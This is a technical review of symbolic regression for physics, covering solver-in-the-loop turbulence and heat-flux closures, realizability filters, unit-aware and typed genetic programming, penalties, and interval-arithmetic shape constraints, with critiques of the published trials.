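|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.43% | 0.25% | 0.36% |
| 550 | 0.38% | 1.61% | 2.70% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| 2,000 | 0.23% | 2.85% | 5.48% |
| 5,200 | 0.41% | 21.6% | 35.1% |

The stress errors at 180 and 5,200 are almost the same, but the average velocity error is 86 times as large at 5,200. The balance of forces in the channel explains this. At distance y from the wall,

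$$\rho\nu\frac{dU}{dy}=\tau_w\left(1-\frac yh\right)-\tau,$$

where U is the mean velocity, ν the viscosity, h half the channel's width, $\tau_w$ the friction at the wall and τ the size of the turbulent shear stress. The solver gets the velocity gradient from the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

Halfway between the wall and the centre, at a Reynolds number of 5,200, turbulence carries about 99.8% of the total stress and viscosity about 0.2%. A 0.4% error in the turbulent stress is therefore twice the viscous stress, enough to triple the velocity gradient or reverse its sign. At a Reynolds number of 180, viscosity carries about 5%, and the same error changes the gradient by only about 7%.

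The problem largely disappears if the stress depends on the velocity gradient. With τ = ρν_t dU/dy, the balance becomes

$$\rho(\nu+\nu_t)\frac{dU}{dy}=\tau_w\left(1-\frac yh\right),$$

and an error of 0.4% in ν_t changes the gradient by at most about 0.4%. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach for Augmenting Turbulence Models* gives the physical reason: at high Reynolds numbers, the mean velocity depends on how the stress responds to the gradient, and that 2018 paper concludes that a stress fixed in advance cannot give the right flow.

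Wu and colleagues note that this amplification is weaker in formulas from symbolic regression, so it is probably not the main reason the frozen formula did worse in the turbine.

### Compensating for the rest of the solver

A more likely reason is that the formula's inputs change. Duraisamy points out that frozen training uses inputs from the detailed simulation, while the solver supplies its own estimates of the turbulence's energy and time scale. Those estimates can be far from the true values even when the solver predicts the mean flow well, because modellers tuned the equations to predict the mean flow. He cites work in which using exact values of the energy and dissipation did not improve the eddy viscosity model.

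Neural networks have the same problem. In *DPM* (2019), a network trained on stored data from a direct simulation performed poorly inside a solver that resolves only the larger eddies. A network trained through the solver did substantially better.

Solver-in-the-loop training fits the formula to the inputs it will receive in use. Zemmour, Gloerfelt and Cinnella (2026) write in *CFD-driven symbolic regression of RANS transition models* that calibration can then compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. This is useful, but it makes the formula weaker evidence about turbulence. Some of the 257% increase in diffusion may make up for a steady solver's inability to represent the vortices that a blade sheds. If someone later fixed that fault, the same formula could mix the wake too much.

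Some problems have no unique stored target to match. Zemmour and colleagues model where smooth flow becomes turbulent using intermittency, the fraction of time that the flow at a point is turbulent. Its value in detailed data depends on the threshold for calling flow turbulent, so they fitted their correction to mean velocities from the solver, using flat-plate flows. Without retraining, the correction improved heat-transfer predictions for a turbine blade at all four operating conditions, reducing errors by up to 70%.

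They used regression rather than an evolutionary search, which typically needs many compute-intensive solver runs. *A Surrogate-Augmented Symbolic CFD-Driven Training Framework for Accelerating Multi-objective Physical Model Development* (2025) keeps the evolutionary search but reduces the computation by using surrogates, which are fast approximations of the solver. Surrogates can add further error to the score, so the winning formulas still need full solver runs.

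### Better heat flux, worse temperature

Xu, Ooi and Sandberg (2021), in *Data-Driven Algebraic Models of the Turbulent Prandtl Number for Buoyancy-Affected Flow*, evolved closures for heat instead of momentum. Their flow was air between a hot and a cold vertical wall, and they took its velocities from direct simulations, so that errors in the velocity could not affect the comparison. The mean temperature Θ satisfies

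$$-\alpha\frac{d\Theta}{dy}+\overline{v\theta}=q,$$

where α is the air's thermal diffusivity, q is the constant total heat flux and $\overline{v\theta}$ is the part that turbulence carries. The closure is

$$\overline{v\theta}=-f\,\nu_t\frac{d\Theta}{dy}.$$

The usual model sets f to 1.111. The program evolved f as a formula in I and J, which measure the velocity and temperature gradients. Frozen training minimised the squared error in the turbulent heat flux,

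$$\int\left(\overline{v\theta}_{\text{detailed}}-\overline{v\theta}_{\text{model}}\right)^2dy.$$

Solver-in-the-loop training instead scored the resulting temperature, its gradient, the rate of heat transfer at the wall, or a combination.

When buoyancy alone drove the air, frozen training worked fairly well. Its formulas had heat-transfer errors of at most 9.5%, compared with up to 28.7% for the usual model. Formulas scored on temperature in the solver had heat-transfer errors of up to 18.3%, so including the solver did not help with heat transfer, which was not part of the score.

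When a pressure difference also drove the air, every frozen formula improved the prediction of turbulent heat flux, and the one trained at medium buoyancy cut the heat-transfer error to about 5%. But the usual model predicted temperature better than the frozen formulas, except at the strongest buoyancy. The solver-trained formulas predicted heat flux better than the frozen one, although frozen training had rewarded accurate heat flux.

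Combining the two equations suggests why flux and temperature can disagree:

$$\frac{d\Theta}{dy}=-\frac{q}{\alpha+f\nu_t}.$$

Most of the temperature change occurs near the walls, where ν_t is small. The frozen score adds up squared errors in the turbulent flux, which is largest away from the walls. A formula can therefore lower its total error by fitting the middle of the channel better, while predicting the temperature near the walls less accurately.

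Two solver-trained formulas predicted temperature less well than the usual model, even though their scores included temperature. The usual model is the constant f = 1.111, which the program could have produced. If this constant also scores better than the two formulas on the training flow, then by the check described at the start of the report, the problem was the search, not the score. The best formula, f = 1.090 − I, came from a score that combined temperature with its gradient. Xu and colleagues ran about 20,000 solver calculations per search in roughly 27 hours on a personal computer, so a longer search would have been feasible.

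### Correct flow, impossible stresses

A model can also predict the flow correctly from incorrect stresses. In Duraisamy's example, researchers inferred the stresses in a channel from its mean velocity. The result matched the velocity and the shear stress very well, but not the relative strength of the fluctuations in different directions. The mean velocity in a channel depends only on the shear stress, so errors in the other stress components don't change a score based on velocity.

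Some wrong stresses are impossible for any fluid. A Reynolds stress is an average of products of fluctuations, so the stress along any direction n is

$$\sum_{i,j}n_i\tau_{ij}n_j=\rho\,\overline{(n\cdot u)^2}\ge 0.$$

A stress is realizable if it meets this condition in every direction, which means its matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose a model gives normal stresses of 1 in two directions and a shear stress of 1.5 between them. The stress along one diagonal is then (1 + 1 − 3)/2 = −0.5, which is impossible for an average of squares, even though each entry looks reasonable on its own.

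Engineers often check this on a barycentric map, a triangle whose corners represent turbulence in one direction, equally in two, or equally in three. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ be the eigenvalues of $\tau_{ij}/(2\rho k)-\tfrac13\delta_{ij}$. The weights of the three corners are

$$C_1=\lambda_1-\lambda_2,\qquad C_2=2(\lambda_2-\lambda_3),\qquad C_3=3\lambda_3+1.$$

They always add up to 1, and C₁ and C₂ cannot be negative because of the ordering. The test therefore only needs to check that C₃ ≥ 0, which is equivalent to λ₃ ≥ −⅓.

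Raising diffusion makes this condition harder to meet. In a two-dimensional flow, let σ be the largest eigenvalue of s, and let c be the fractional increase in diffusion. With only the leading term, the stress stays realizable while

$$(1+c)\,\sigma\le\tfrac13.$$

The Boussinesq model reaches the limit at σ = 0.33. With diffusion increased by 257%, as in the turbine formula, it reaches the limit at σ = 0.093. A search that adds diffusion to improve a wake can therefore push the stresses outside the possible range, and a score based only on the wake will not reflect this.

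### Filtering candidates during the solver run

Ansari, Mehta and Akolekar (2026), in *Realizability-Constrained Machine Learning for Turbulence Closures in Wake Flows*, tested a filter for this problem on the wake behind a circular cylinder. They scored each candidate by the squared difference between its mean velocity and that of a detailed simulation at two positions in the wake. Each search evaluated 6,528 candidates over 50 generations, and a full solver run took 5,000 iterations.

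The filter uses residuals, which measure how far the current solution is from satisfying the flow equations. After 1,000 iterations, it rejects a candidate whose largest residual is above about 0.1. After 2,000, it rejects one whose largest residual has not fallen at least tenfold since the previous check, unless the solution has already converged. It then tests the stresses at points throughout the wake and rejects the candidate if the stresses at any point are not realizable, with a small tolerance because the flow is still settling. Rejected candidates get a very poor fitness score, so they do not become parents.

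| | No filter | Residual checks only | Residual and realizability checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates rejected early | 0% | 21.5% | 37.8% |
| Candidates not realizable at convergence | 58.4% | 33.1% | 1.7% |
| Processor hours | 23,159 | about 17,000 | 13,371 |
| Pressure residual of the best model | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ | slightly lower |

The complete filter reduced computing time by 42.3%. Ansari and colleagues call the realizability check the dominant reason, but their figures suggest otherwise, since the residual checks alone saved 26.6%, more than half of the total. Early stopping explains only part of the saving, because the rejections would save only about 25% if every iteration took the same time. The rest may come from avoiding unstable candidates, which caused spikes in running time without the filter.

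The realizability check rejected 16.3% of candidates, but the share that ended up non-realizable fell by 31.4 percentage points. The search must therefore also have produced fewer non-realizable candidates, presumably because the rejected ones left no offspring.

### Accuracy and half-converged runs

The Boussinesq model had a cost of 0.046 on the cylinder wake. The search with the complete filter reached about 0.026, and the search without a filter reached a cost about 5% lower. Ansari and colleagues describe this difference as a small trade-off between accuracy and physical admissibility.

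The 5% gain in accuracy may not be real. Some candidates reportedly get deceptively good scores from partly converged runs, whose wake profiles can be jagged or oscillating. The best model from the unfiltered search had a pressure residual that stopped falling at around 10⁻³, and its pressure field oscillated. Its score was therefore based on a flow that did not fully satisfy the solver's equations. Scoring such flows can reward numerical faults, as in the simulator exploits in the case reports, although nobody has shown how much of the 5% came from such faults.

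No realizable candidate from the unfiltered search scored below 0.0276, so that search's best model, at about 0.025, must have been non-realizable. Running the unfiltered search and discarding the non-realizable models at the end would have produced a worse model than the filtered search found, and would have used 73% more computing time.

The formulas differ as the limit on σ suggests. The leading term raises diffusion by 336% in the unfiltered winner and by 184% in the winner from the complete filter. The constant in the coefficient of V² falls from 11.77 in the unfiltered formula to 2 in the filtered one.

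Realizable stresses can still be inaccurate. The filtered model's peak shear stress was 0.055 in dimensionless units, compared with 0.025 for the Boussinesq model and 0.11 in the detailed simulation. It closed less than half of the gap between the Boussinesq model and the simulation, even though its velocity profile was much better.

### Tests on other shapes

Ansari and colleagues then used the filtered model on three other shapes without retraining it. It predicted a minimum velocity of 0.37 times the incoming speed at one position behind a rectangular cylinder five times as long as it is high. This was close to the reference value, while the Boussinesq model gave about 0.1. The filtered model also improved the wake predictions for an aerofoil and a submarine-like hull, at Reynolds numbers up to nearly 300 times that of the training flow. The stresses remained realizable throughout the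 region where the researchers applied the model.

These tests are good evidence that the formula is useful beyond one cylinder. They are weaker evidence that the filter is the reason, because they compared the formula with the Boussinesq model and not with the unfiltered winner. Zhao and colleagues' turbine formula also transferred to new flows, though it was trained without a realizability filter. Running the unfiltered winner on the same three shapes would test whether the filter was responsible.

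### Penalties and cheaper checks

A penalty in the score may work less well than rejection. Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, trained a neural closure with and without a penalty for non-realizable stresses. On flows like those in training, 0.09% of predictions were non-realizable without the penalty and 0.58% with it. On a new geometry, the figures were 4.35% and 5.08%. They explain that the penalty acts on the size of the violations, not their number, so the number can rise slightly.

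Their percentages are of individual predictions, whereas Ansari and colleagues count whole models and reject a model for a violation at a single point. A closure with violations at 0.09% of points could therefore fail the cylinder filter. The two studies also use different types of model and training methods, so comparing them does not directly test penalties against hard constraints.

The order of the checks affects how much computation they require. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* describes a scheme that tests every candidate's stresses for realizability, which requires no solver run. It runs the checks that need more computation, such as whether the stress falls to zero correctly at a wall, only on candidates that have already improved on the best score. Testing realizability on stored inputs cannot replace testing it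 inside the solver, because a formula can give realizable stresses on those inputs and impossible ones on the inputs the solver computes.

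## Trials of objectives constrained by domain knowledge

The realizability filter for turbulence models rejects stresses that no fluid could have. Practitioners often know other things about an answer before they find it, such as its units, its value at one point, or whether it should rise or fall with some input. They can use this knowledge to limit which formulas the program can generate, or build it into the score.

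### The falling body again

The best straight line through the three readings was d = 19.6t − 16.33, with an RMSE of 2.31 m. If we require that the body has fallen no distance at t = 0 and that the distance always rises with time, the best line becomes d = 12.6t and the RMSE rises to 6.59 m. The prediction for 10 seconds also gets worse, dropping from 180 m to 126 m, while the law gives 490 m. Both requirements are true, but the model is still a straight line, so it can't match the law.

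Requiring the body to start from rest excludes 12.6t, because its speed at t = 0 is 12.6 m/s. That still doesn't single out the law. The formula

$$d=4.9t^2+0.5\,t^2(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$$

starts at zero, starts from rest, always rises and fits all three readings exactly. After 10 seconds it puts the body 25,690 m down.

Requiring consistent units does exclude it. Suppose the inputs are t, in seconds, and the acceleration of gravity g, in m/s², and all constants are dimensionless. The product $g^a t^b$ has units of $\mathrm{m}^a\,\mathrm{s}^{\,b-2a}$, so it is a distance only if a = 1 and b = 2. The formula must then be a constant times gt², and fitting it to the readings gives a constant of 0.5.

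| Formula | Zero at t = 0 | Always rises | Starts from rest | Correct units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6t − 16.33 | no | yes | no | no |
| 12.6t | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4.9t² + 0.5t²(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.5gt² | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Units restrict the formula this much here only because the inputs can't be combined into a quantity without units. If the height of the bridge, h, were also an input, gt²/h would have no units, and the rule would allow gt² multiplied by any function of gt²/h.

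### Formulas with the right units

Dimensionally aware genetic programming, which Keijzer and Babovic introduced in 1999, builds this rule into the search. Durasevic, Jakobovic and colleagues tested a simple version in *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Dimensionally-Aware Genetic Programming Featuring Feynman Equations* (2020). Their program stores the units of each quantity as five exponents, for length, time, mass, temperature and voltage, so acceleration is [1, −2, 0, 0, 0]. Multiplication adds the exponents and division subtracts them. Addition and subtraction require both quantities to have the same exponents.

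The program starts with every product of powers of the inputs that has the same units as the output, using exponents from −3 to 3. It then tries every permitted change, such as replacing part of the formula with another part that has the same units, and keeps the best one, repeating this until no change improves the formula. It also fits a scale and an offset to each candidate.

The test used 27 of the Feynman formulas, with 100 noiseless data points for each. For 13 of them, the first formula the program tried was correct apart from its scale. The program also needed fewer evaluations than ordinary genetic programming on harder cases. It solved the equation for a charged particle oscillating in an electric field in 2,042 evaluations, while ordinary genetic programming solved it in five of 50 runs, at an estimated 940,000 evaluations per success.

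The unit-aware program solved 23 of the 27 problems, while ordinary genetic programming solved 26 at least once. Two of the four problems the unit-aware program missed needed a square root or a cosine, which it didn't have. The other two were a kinetic energy, ½m(v² + u² + w²), and a centre of mass. Both have several inputs with the same units, so a unit check can't distinguish, for example, mv² from mvu. Of 39 further formulas, the unit-aware program solved 28 and the ordinary one 29.

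Using units therefore reduced the work needed on most of these problems without increasing the number solved. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unit rule, because Durasevic and colleagues compared a deterministic local search with an evolutionary one. A more informative test would add only the unit rule to the evolutionary program.

### Typed operators

Adding two quantities can be meaningless even when they have the same units. In a model of heat flow on a mesh, for example, a temperature is defined at a point, and a temperature difference is defined on the edge between two points. Strongly typed genetic programming can prevent such sums by specifying the types each operator accepts and returns. Mutation and crossover then produce only expressions that satisfy these types.

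In *Discovering Interpretable Physical Models Using Symbolic Regression and Discrete Exterior Calculus*, Manti and Lucantonio (2023) assigned types to quantities on points, edges and faces. Each candidate was a formula for a system's energy. The program found the state with the lowest energy and compared it with the data.

On the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat flow among other things, 66% of 50 runs with a penalty for formula length recovered the correct energy, compared with 60% without the penalty. The best formulas from the unpenalized runs averaged 40 nodes, though nine were enough. When the runs were restarted from those long formulas with the penalty added, all 50 reached the correct energy within 20 generations.

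In a problem about stretched and sheared elastic sheets, 92% of runs succeeded. The four best formulas all fitted the data almost perfectly, but Manti and Lucantonio showed by algebra that three of them were physically inadmissible. The correct energy contains a term that squares the strain and then sums it over the sheet, but the three formulas summed the strain before squaring it. For a uniform deformation, doubling the sheet's area should double the energy, but it quadruples this term in the three formulas. The data did not reveal the error because every sheet had an area of 1, and 1² = 1. If the 92% counts formulas like these as successes, the runs found the true law less often than that.

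Ordinary symbolic regression did much worse on the elastic sheets. Manti and Lucantonio attribute this to its lack of operations on tensors, the matrices that describe strain and stress. The larger set of operations may therefore have helped more than the ban on mismatched types.

### Forms that guarantee a property

Some properties are hard to check in a finished formula but easy to build in. For example, a model of rubber gives the energy W stored by a deformation, and engineers want W to be polyconvex. If W is polyconvex and also grows fast enough, the equations for a loaded body are guaranteed to have a solution.

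Bahmani and Sun (2023), in *Physics-constrained symbolic model discovery for polyconvex incompressible hyperelastic materials*, restrict the energy to

$$W=\psi_1(I_1)+\psi_2(I_2),$$

$$I_1=\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\lambda_3^2,\qquad I_2=\lambda_1^2\lambda_2^2+\lambda_2^2\lambda_3^2+\lambda_3^2\lambda_1^2,$$

where the λs are the stretches in three perpendicular directions. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are convex (their slopes never fall) and never decrease, W is polyconvex. They first train two small neural networks that are convex and rising by construction, and then use genetic programming to turn each into a formula. This also makes the search easier, since each formula has only one input.

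However, this form excludes any energy with a product of I₁ and I₂, even if the material has one. Bahmani and Sun acknowledge that the restriction may reduce what the model can express. They object to penalties because training makes violations small without eliminating them, so a model can break the rule on deformations outside its data.

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data-Driven Discovery of Material Models Based on Symbolic Regression*, encountered a related problem when modelling human brain tissue. They evolved energies written in terms of I₁ and I₂, of stretches, or of strains. All three kinds were convex over the range of the training data, but Hou and colleagues warn that those based on stretches could lose convexity at large deformations.

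### Penalties and their weight

A penalty is easier to add, because it leaves the list of possible formulas alone. Medina, Gangan and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*, scored each formula by

$$\text{score}=\text{RMSE}+\lambda\,\phi+\text{complexity},$$

with lower scores better. For most of their constraints, φ is 1 if the formula breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. They set λ to 100.

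The effect of setting a penalty λ to 100 depends on the units of the error. Suppose we add λ to the error of any line that doesn't start at zero, then choose the line with the lowest score. In metres, 12.6t scores 6.59 and the better-fitting line scores 2.31 + 100, so we choose 12.6t. In millimetres, they score 6,590 and 2,310 + 100, so we choose the line that breaks the constraint. To favour 12.6t, λ has to exceed the difference in error, 4.28 m.

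A graded penalty gives the search more guidance, but a line that misses zero can still score best if it fits the data well enough. If the penalty is λ times the distance by which the line misses zero, and λ is 0.2, the best line is about 18.0t − 12.5, which misses by 12.5 m. The best line passes through zero only when λ is above about 0.35. If the penalty is λ times the square of the distance, the best line gets closer to zero as λ grows but never passes exactly through it.

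Medina and colleagues tested four constraints, one at a time, on the task of rediscovering Newton's law of gravitation from ten data points with a deliberately short search. Requiring the force to become infinite at zero distance increased the rate of rediscovery by about 10%. Requiring the force to be positive, to change in the right direction, or to level off lowered the rate. They suggest that the first constraint helped because 1/r, a piece of the true law, is enough to satisfy it, while formulas quite unlike the law can satisfy the others.

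If the constraints were coded correctly, none of them penalized the true law, and every wrong formula scored the same as before or worse. The constraints must therefore have hurt the search, perhaps by removing wrong formulas that contained useful pieces. Medina and colleagues found it better to apply constraints only early in a run.

A symmetry constraint on the formula for the distance between two points in polar coordinates cut the average number of data points needed from 213 to 139 (p = 0.061). With a little noise, it cut the average from 71 to 59 (p = 0.443). Neither result is strong, and three of the four gravity constraints made things worse, so the paper's conclusion that constraints let a search work with less data is overstated.

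### A differential equation in the score

Sometimes the practitioner already knows the differential equation and wants a formula that solves it. For this case, *Genetic Programming Based Symbolic Regression for Analytical Solutions to Differential Equations* (Oh, Amici and colleagues, 2023) uses physics-regularised fitness, which adds the equation's residual (how far a candidate is from satisfying it) to the score.

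One of their tests was a beam 10 units long, resting on supports at its ends under an even load. Its deflection u satisfies

$$\frac{d^4u}{dx^4}=c,\qquad u=\frac{d^2u}{dx^2}=0\ \text{ at both ends,}$$

with c = 0.00005. The solution is

$$u=\frac{c}{24}\left(x^4-20x^3+1000x\right).$$

The program averages the squares of the errors at the data points, the residuals of the equation at nine points along the beam, and the curvatures at the two ends. It can calculate the derivatives exactly because each candidate is a formula.

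Three readings, at the ends and the middle, show why the residual helps. A parabola passes through all three:

$$u=0.00026\,x(10-x).$$

A parabola through the readings is simpler than the solution and has no error at those points, but it is about 5% too high a quarter of the way along the beam. The error shows up in the residual, because the fourth derivative of a parabola is zero when it should be c.

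Oh and colleagues ran each version 30 times and counted a run as successful only if it found the exact solution. In one set of runs, the program could only add, subtract and multiply. In another, it could also use powers, division and sines, which the solution doesn't need.

| Score | Readings | Success, needed operators only | Success, extra operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 3 | 0% | 0% |
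| Data only | 5 | about 75% | 0% |
| Data only | 11 | 100% | about 85% |
| Data and equation | 2 | 100% | just over 50% |
| Data and equation | 3 | 100% | about 95% |
| Data and equation | 11 | 100% | 100% |

The failed runs that had three or five readings and no equation matched the readings closely but were wrong between them. Five readings were often enough with the short list of operators because only one polynomial of degree four or less passes through five points. Once sines were available, many other formulas also passed through the same points.

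Sines also fooled the score that included the equation. With only the two end readings, the search often returned formulas such as

$$a+b\sin\!\left(c+\sin\!\left(\tfrac{x}{c}-d+\tfrac{e}{c}\right)\right),$$

with constants that made the residual small at the evenly spaced points where the program checked it. More points, placed at random, stopped this. Oh and colleagues advise repeating a search with extra points to see whether the form of the answer changes.

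This method takes the physics as an input. It can find a formula for how a beam bends, but it can't discover that the fourth derivative is the relevant one. For the falling body, the equation d″ = g and the initial conditions (zero distance and zero velocity) determine that d = 0.5gt² without any readings.

### How to check a slope everywhere

Often a practitioner doesn't know the equation relating two quantities, perhaps only that friction should fall as pressure rises. This kind of knowledge can be expressed as a shape constraint, which is a condition on a function's values or derivatives over a whole region. A computer can check the constraint at sample points, but this can miss violations between them. It can also try to bound the derivative over the whole region, but a loose bound can lead it to reject functions that satisfy the constraint.

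Suppose the program checks at each whole second that the distance fallen is rising. The formula

$$d=4.9t^2+10\sin(2\pi t)$$

passes every check and fits all three readings exactly. Its slope is 9.8t + 62.8 cos(2πt), which is positive at every whole second and −57.9 at half a second, when the body is shooting back up. Samples also become expensive with many inputs, since ten values for each of nine inputs make a billion combinations.

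Interval arithmetic replaces each input by its whole range and works through the formula with ranges instead of numbers:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d],\qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

For t between 0 and 10, the two parts of that slope lie in [0, 98] and [−62.8, 62.8]. Their sum lies in [−62.8, 160.8], so the program can't confirm that the slope is positive and rejects the formula. Any formula that passes is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, and the check takes little longer than computing one prediction.

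The weakness is that the method treats repeated inputs as unrelated. Take the true law, written as 5t² − 0.1t². Its slope is 10t − 0.2t, which is 9.8t and never negative. Interval arithmetic gives

$$[0,100]-[0,2]=[-2,100],$$

because it allows t to be 0 in one term and 10 in the other. The program would reject the correct law for the way it is written. Simplifying the formula first fixes this case. Splitting the range helps too: between 1 and 10 seconds the bound becomes [8, 99.8], which passes, and the worst violation between 0 and 1 shrinks to 0.2.

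*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) describes a different approach that Bladek and Krawiec took in 2019. Their program uses a logic solver to look for a point where a candidate breaks the constraint, and adds any point it finds to the training data.

### The 2021 trial

Kronberger and colleagues built interval arithmetic into genetic programming. For each candidate, the program calculates the derivatives, bounds them, and compares the bounds with the constraints. A candidate that fails gets an error (one minus R-squared) of 100%, the same as the best constant prediction. The program calculates the real error only for candidates that pass.

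The experiments covered 42 problems: 19 known formulas, each with and without a little noise, and four sets of real measurements. The constraints for the known formulas came from the formulas themselves, while specialists set the constraints for friction and metal stress. Each program ran 30 times per problem, and the results were then tested at a million random points.

The programs usually returned a formula that obeyed all the rules when they had constraints, but seldom did without them, except on easy problems where they found the exact answer. However, the constrained formulas were generally less accurate on new data. Test error was lower without constraints on 27 of the 42 problems for plain genetic programming, and on 32 for a version that tunes constants.

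| Real measurements | Plain, without constraints | Plain, with | Tuned constants, without | Tuned constants, with | Constrained polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static friction | 7.2% | 10.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| Dynamic friction | 8.3% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Stress in hot aluminium | 8.4% | 34.1% | 4.7% | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| Cars | 75.2% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 77.7% | 73.8% |

Kronberger and colleagues had hoped for the opposite, because a true constraint adds information. The constraints were certainly true of the known formulas, so the intended answer satisfied them and fitted at least as well as anything the program returned. By the check at the start of this report, either the search failed to find that answer or interval arithmetic rejected it. They list both as possible causes, along with a loss of variety in the population, but don't determine which was responsible.

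A standard solver can find the best constrained polynomial directly, without evolution. These polynomials had the best results of any constrained method, which supports the view that the constraints themselves were not to blame. However, the polynomials often had more than a thousand terms, so they are useless to anyone who wants a readable formula.

The scoring rule probably made the search harder. A formula that breaks a constraint slightly gets the same 100% as one that breaks it everywhere, so selection can't favor the one that is closer to satisfying it. A constant has zero slope, so it breaks no rule about rising or falling, and some constrained runs on the friction data did end with constants.

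Another of their programs keeps candidates that violate the constraints in a separate population and selects them for smaller violations. The split between this program and the unconstrained version was closer to even, with the unconstrained version more accurate on 19 of the 42 problems.

The constrained formulas also extrapolated better. Many unconstrained friction models diverged to infinity at temperatures near zero, while the constrained models' predictions stayed reasonable. This may matter more to a control engineer than a few points of average error.

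### One objective for each constraint

*Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) made the size of each constraint violation a separate objective alongside the error, instead of rejecting candidates that violated a constraint. The true law written as 5t² − 0.1t² would now have a violation of 2 and could survive until a mutation simplified it. The paper used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that ranks candidates higher when no other candidate dominates them, and MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many weighted combinations of the objectives.

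In tests on 13 known formulas, 42% to 94% of the formulas produced by unconstrained programs broke at least one constraint, depending on the program and the noise. For NSGA-II and MOEA/D, the rate was under 2%. It reached 12% for a program that rejected formulas that broke a constraint and also tuned constants, because the program rescaled its formulas after checking them.

With no noise, the best constrained program beat the best unconstrained one on only two of the 13 problems. With noise it won on 12, nine and ten, as the noise rose from 10% to 100% of the signal's variance. This comparison flatters the constraints, because it takes the best of five constrained programs and the best of only three unconstrained ones. A fairer one sets a single constrained program against plain genetic programming. The medians that Haider and colleagues published give these counts:

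| Noise | Rejecting violators: better / tied / worse | NSGA-II: better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 / 3 / 10 | 7 / 4 / 2 |
| 10% | 7 / 0 / 6 | 11 / 0 / 2 |
| 30% | 8 / 0 / 5 | 10 / 0 / 3 |
| 100% | 6 / 0 / 7 | 10 / 0 / 3 |

Rejecting candidates that violated shape constraints made plain genetic programming worse on clean data and helped little on noisy data. NSGA-II did better at every noise level, including zero. This suggests that how a constraint is applied matters more than whether there is one. But NSGA-II may just be a better search algorithm, since Haider and colleagues didn't run it without shape constraints. They found no statistically significant difference between NSGA-II and the best unconstrained program.

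They expected the constraints to help most outside the range of the data, but found no general gain there. On one function with 30% noise, the median error of plain genetic programming fell from 377% to 9% when it rejected candidates that violated the constraints. On another function, without noise, the error rose from 28% to 266%. Three other constrained programs had the same error on that function to two decimal places, probably because all four had returned the same constant.

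With many constraints as objectives, almost no candidate dominates another, so selection has little basis for choosing between them. If two candidates differ at random on k objectives, the chance that a given one is better on all of them is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten objectives. NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II, addresses this by spreading the population along preset directions. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (Haider, 2022) compared the two algorithms in ten runs per problem.

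NSGA-III was faster and had a slightly lower median error on all nine problems with published results. Haider says the difference in error is not statistically significant. Still, if the two were equally good, NSGA-III would do better on all nine only about once in 512 tries, so a small advantage is likely. The results leave out the gravitation problem, which has ten constraints and would have been the best test of the idea.

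Checking constraints made the 2021 genetic programming runs about five times as slow, because the check took longer than the scoring. In Ansari and colleagues' 2026 trial on a cylinder wake, where each score required a flow simulation, early rejection saved computing time. Early rejection is therefore more useful when scoring is slow.

### Objections to constraints

A constraint is also a stated objective, and a search can satisfy it without serving its purpose. Constants satisfy the requirement that a function never falls, sines satisfied the beam equation at evenly spaced points, and the elastic energies obeyed every type rule. It is therefore worth testing constrained formulas on something the score left out, such as a sheet of a different size. The case for dropping constraints is weaker, because a formula that exploits one requirement will often fail another. For example, the formula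 that placed the falling body 25,690 m down passed three true constraints but failed the fourth.

A constraint can also be wrong. The unit rule left only gt² because g and t were the only inputs, and that choice rules out air resistance. If drag grows with the square of speed, a body with terminal speed v falls

$$d=\frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\cosh\frac{gt}{v},$$

which has the right units only if v is among the inputs. A practitioner who leaves v out makes this law impossible to find, however good the data.

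One safeguard is to run the search with and without the constraint and compare the errors. For the falling body, the constraint d(0) = 0 adds 4.28 m to the error among straight lines and nothing among parabolas, so a straight line is the wrong model. On the aluminium measurements, the constrained polynomial had an error of 19.5%, while an automated machine-learning program without constraints had 0.15%. A stalled search can't explain the polynomial's error, but polynomials may suit this material badly, or the specialists' constraints may conflict with the measurements. Fitting polynomials of the same degree without the constraints would help to tell which.

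The most serious objection is that a rule taken from accepted theory can hide evidence against that theory. In the galaxy data, a ban on kinks would have removed the six best formulas, whether or not the kinks were artefacts. The usual reply is that a rule like the conservation of energy rests on far more evidence than a hundred noisy readings, so a slightly better fit is no reason to give up the rule. This holds for well-tested laws but not for every specialist's expectation.

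Making violation of the rule a separate objective avoids some of the danger. The Pareto front then includes formulas that break the rule and fit better, so a physicist can see how much accuracy is lost by following it. An engineer who needs a friction model for a clutch may have no use for those formulas, because a model with the wrong slope could make the controller unstable even if it fits well.
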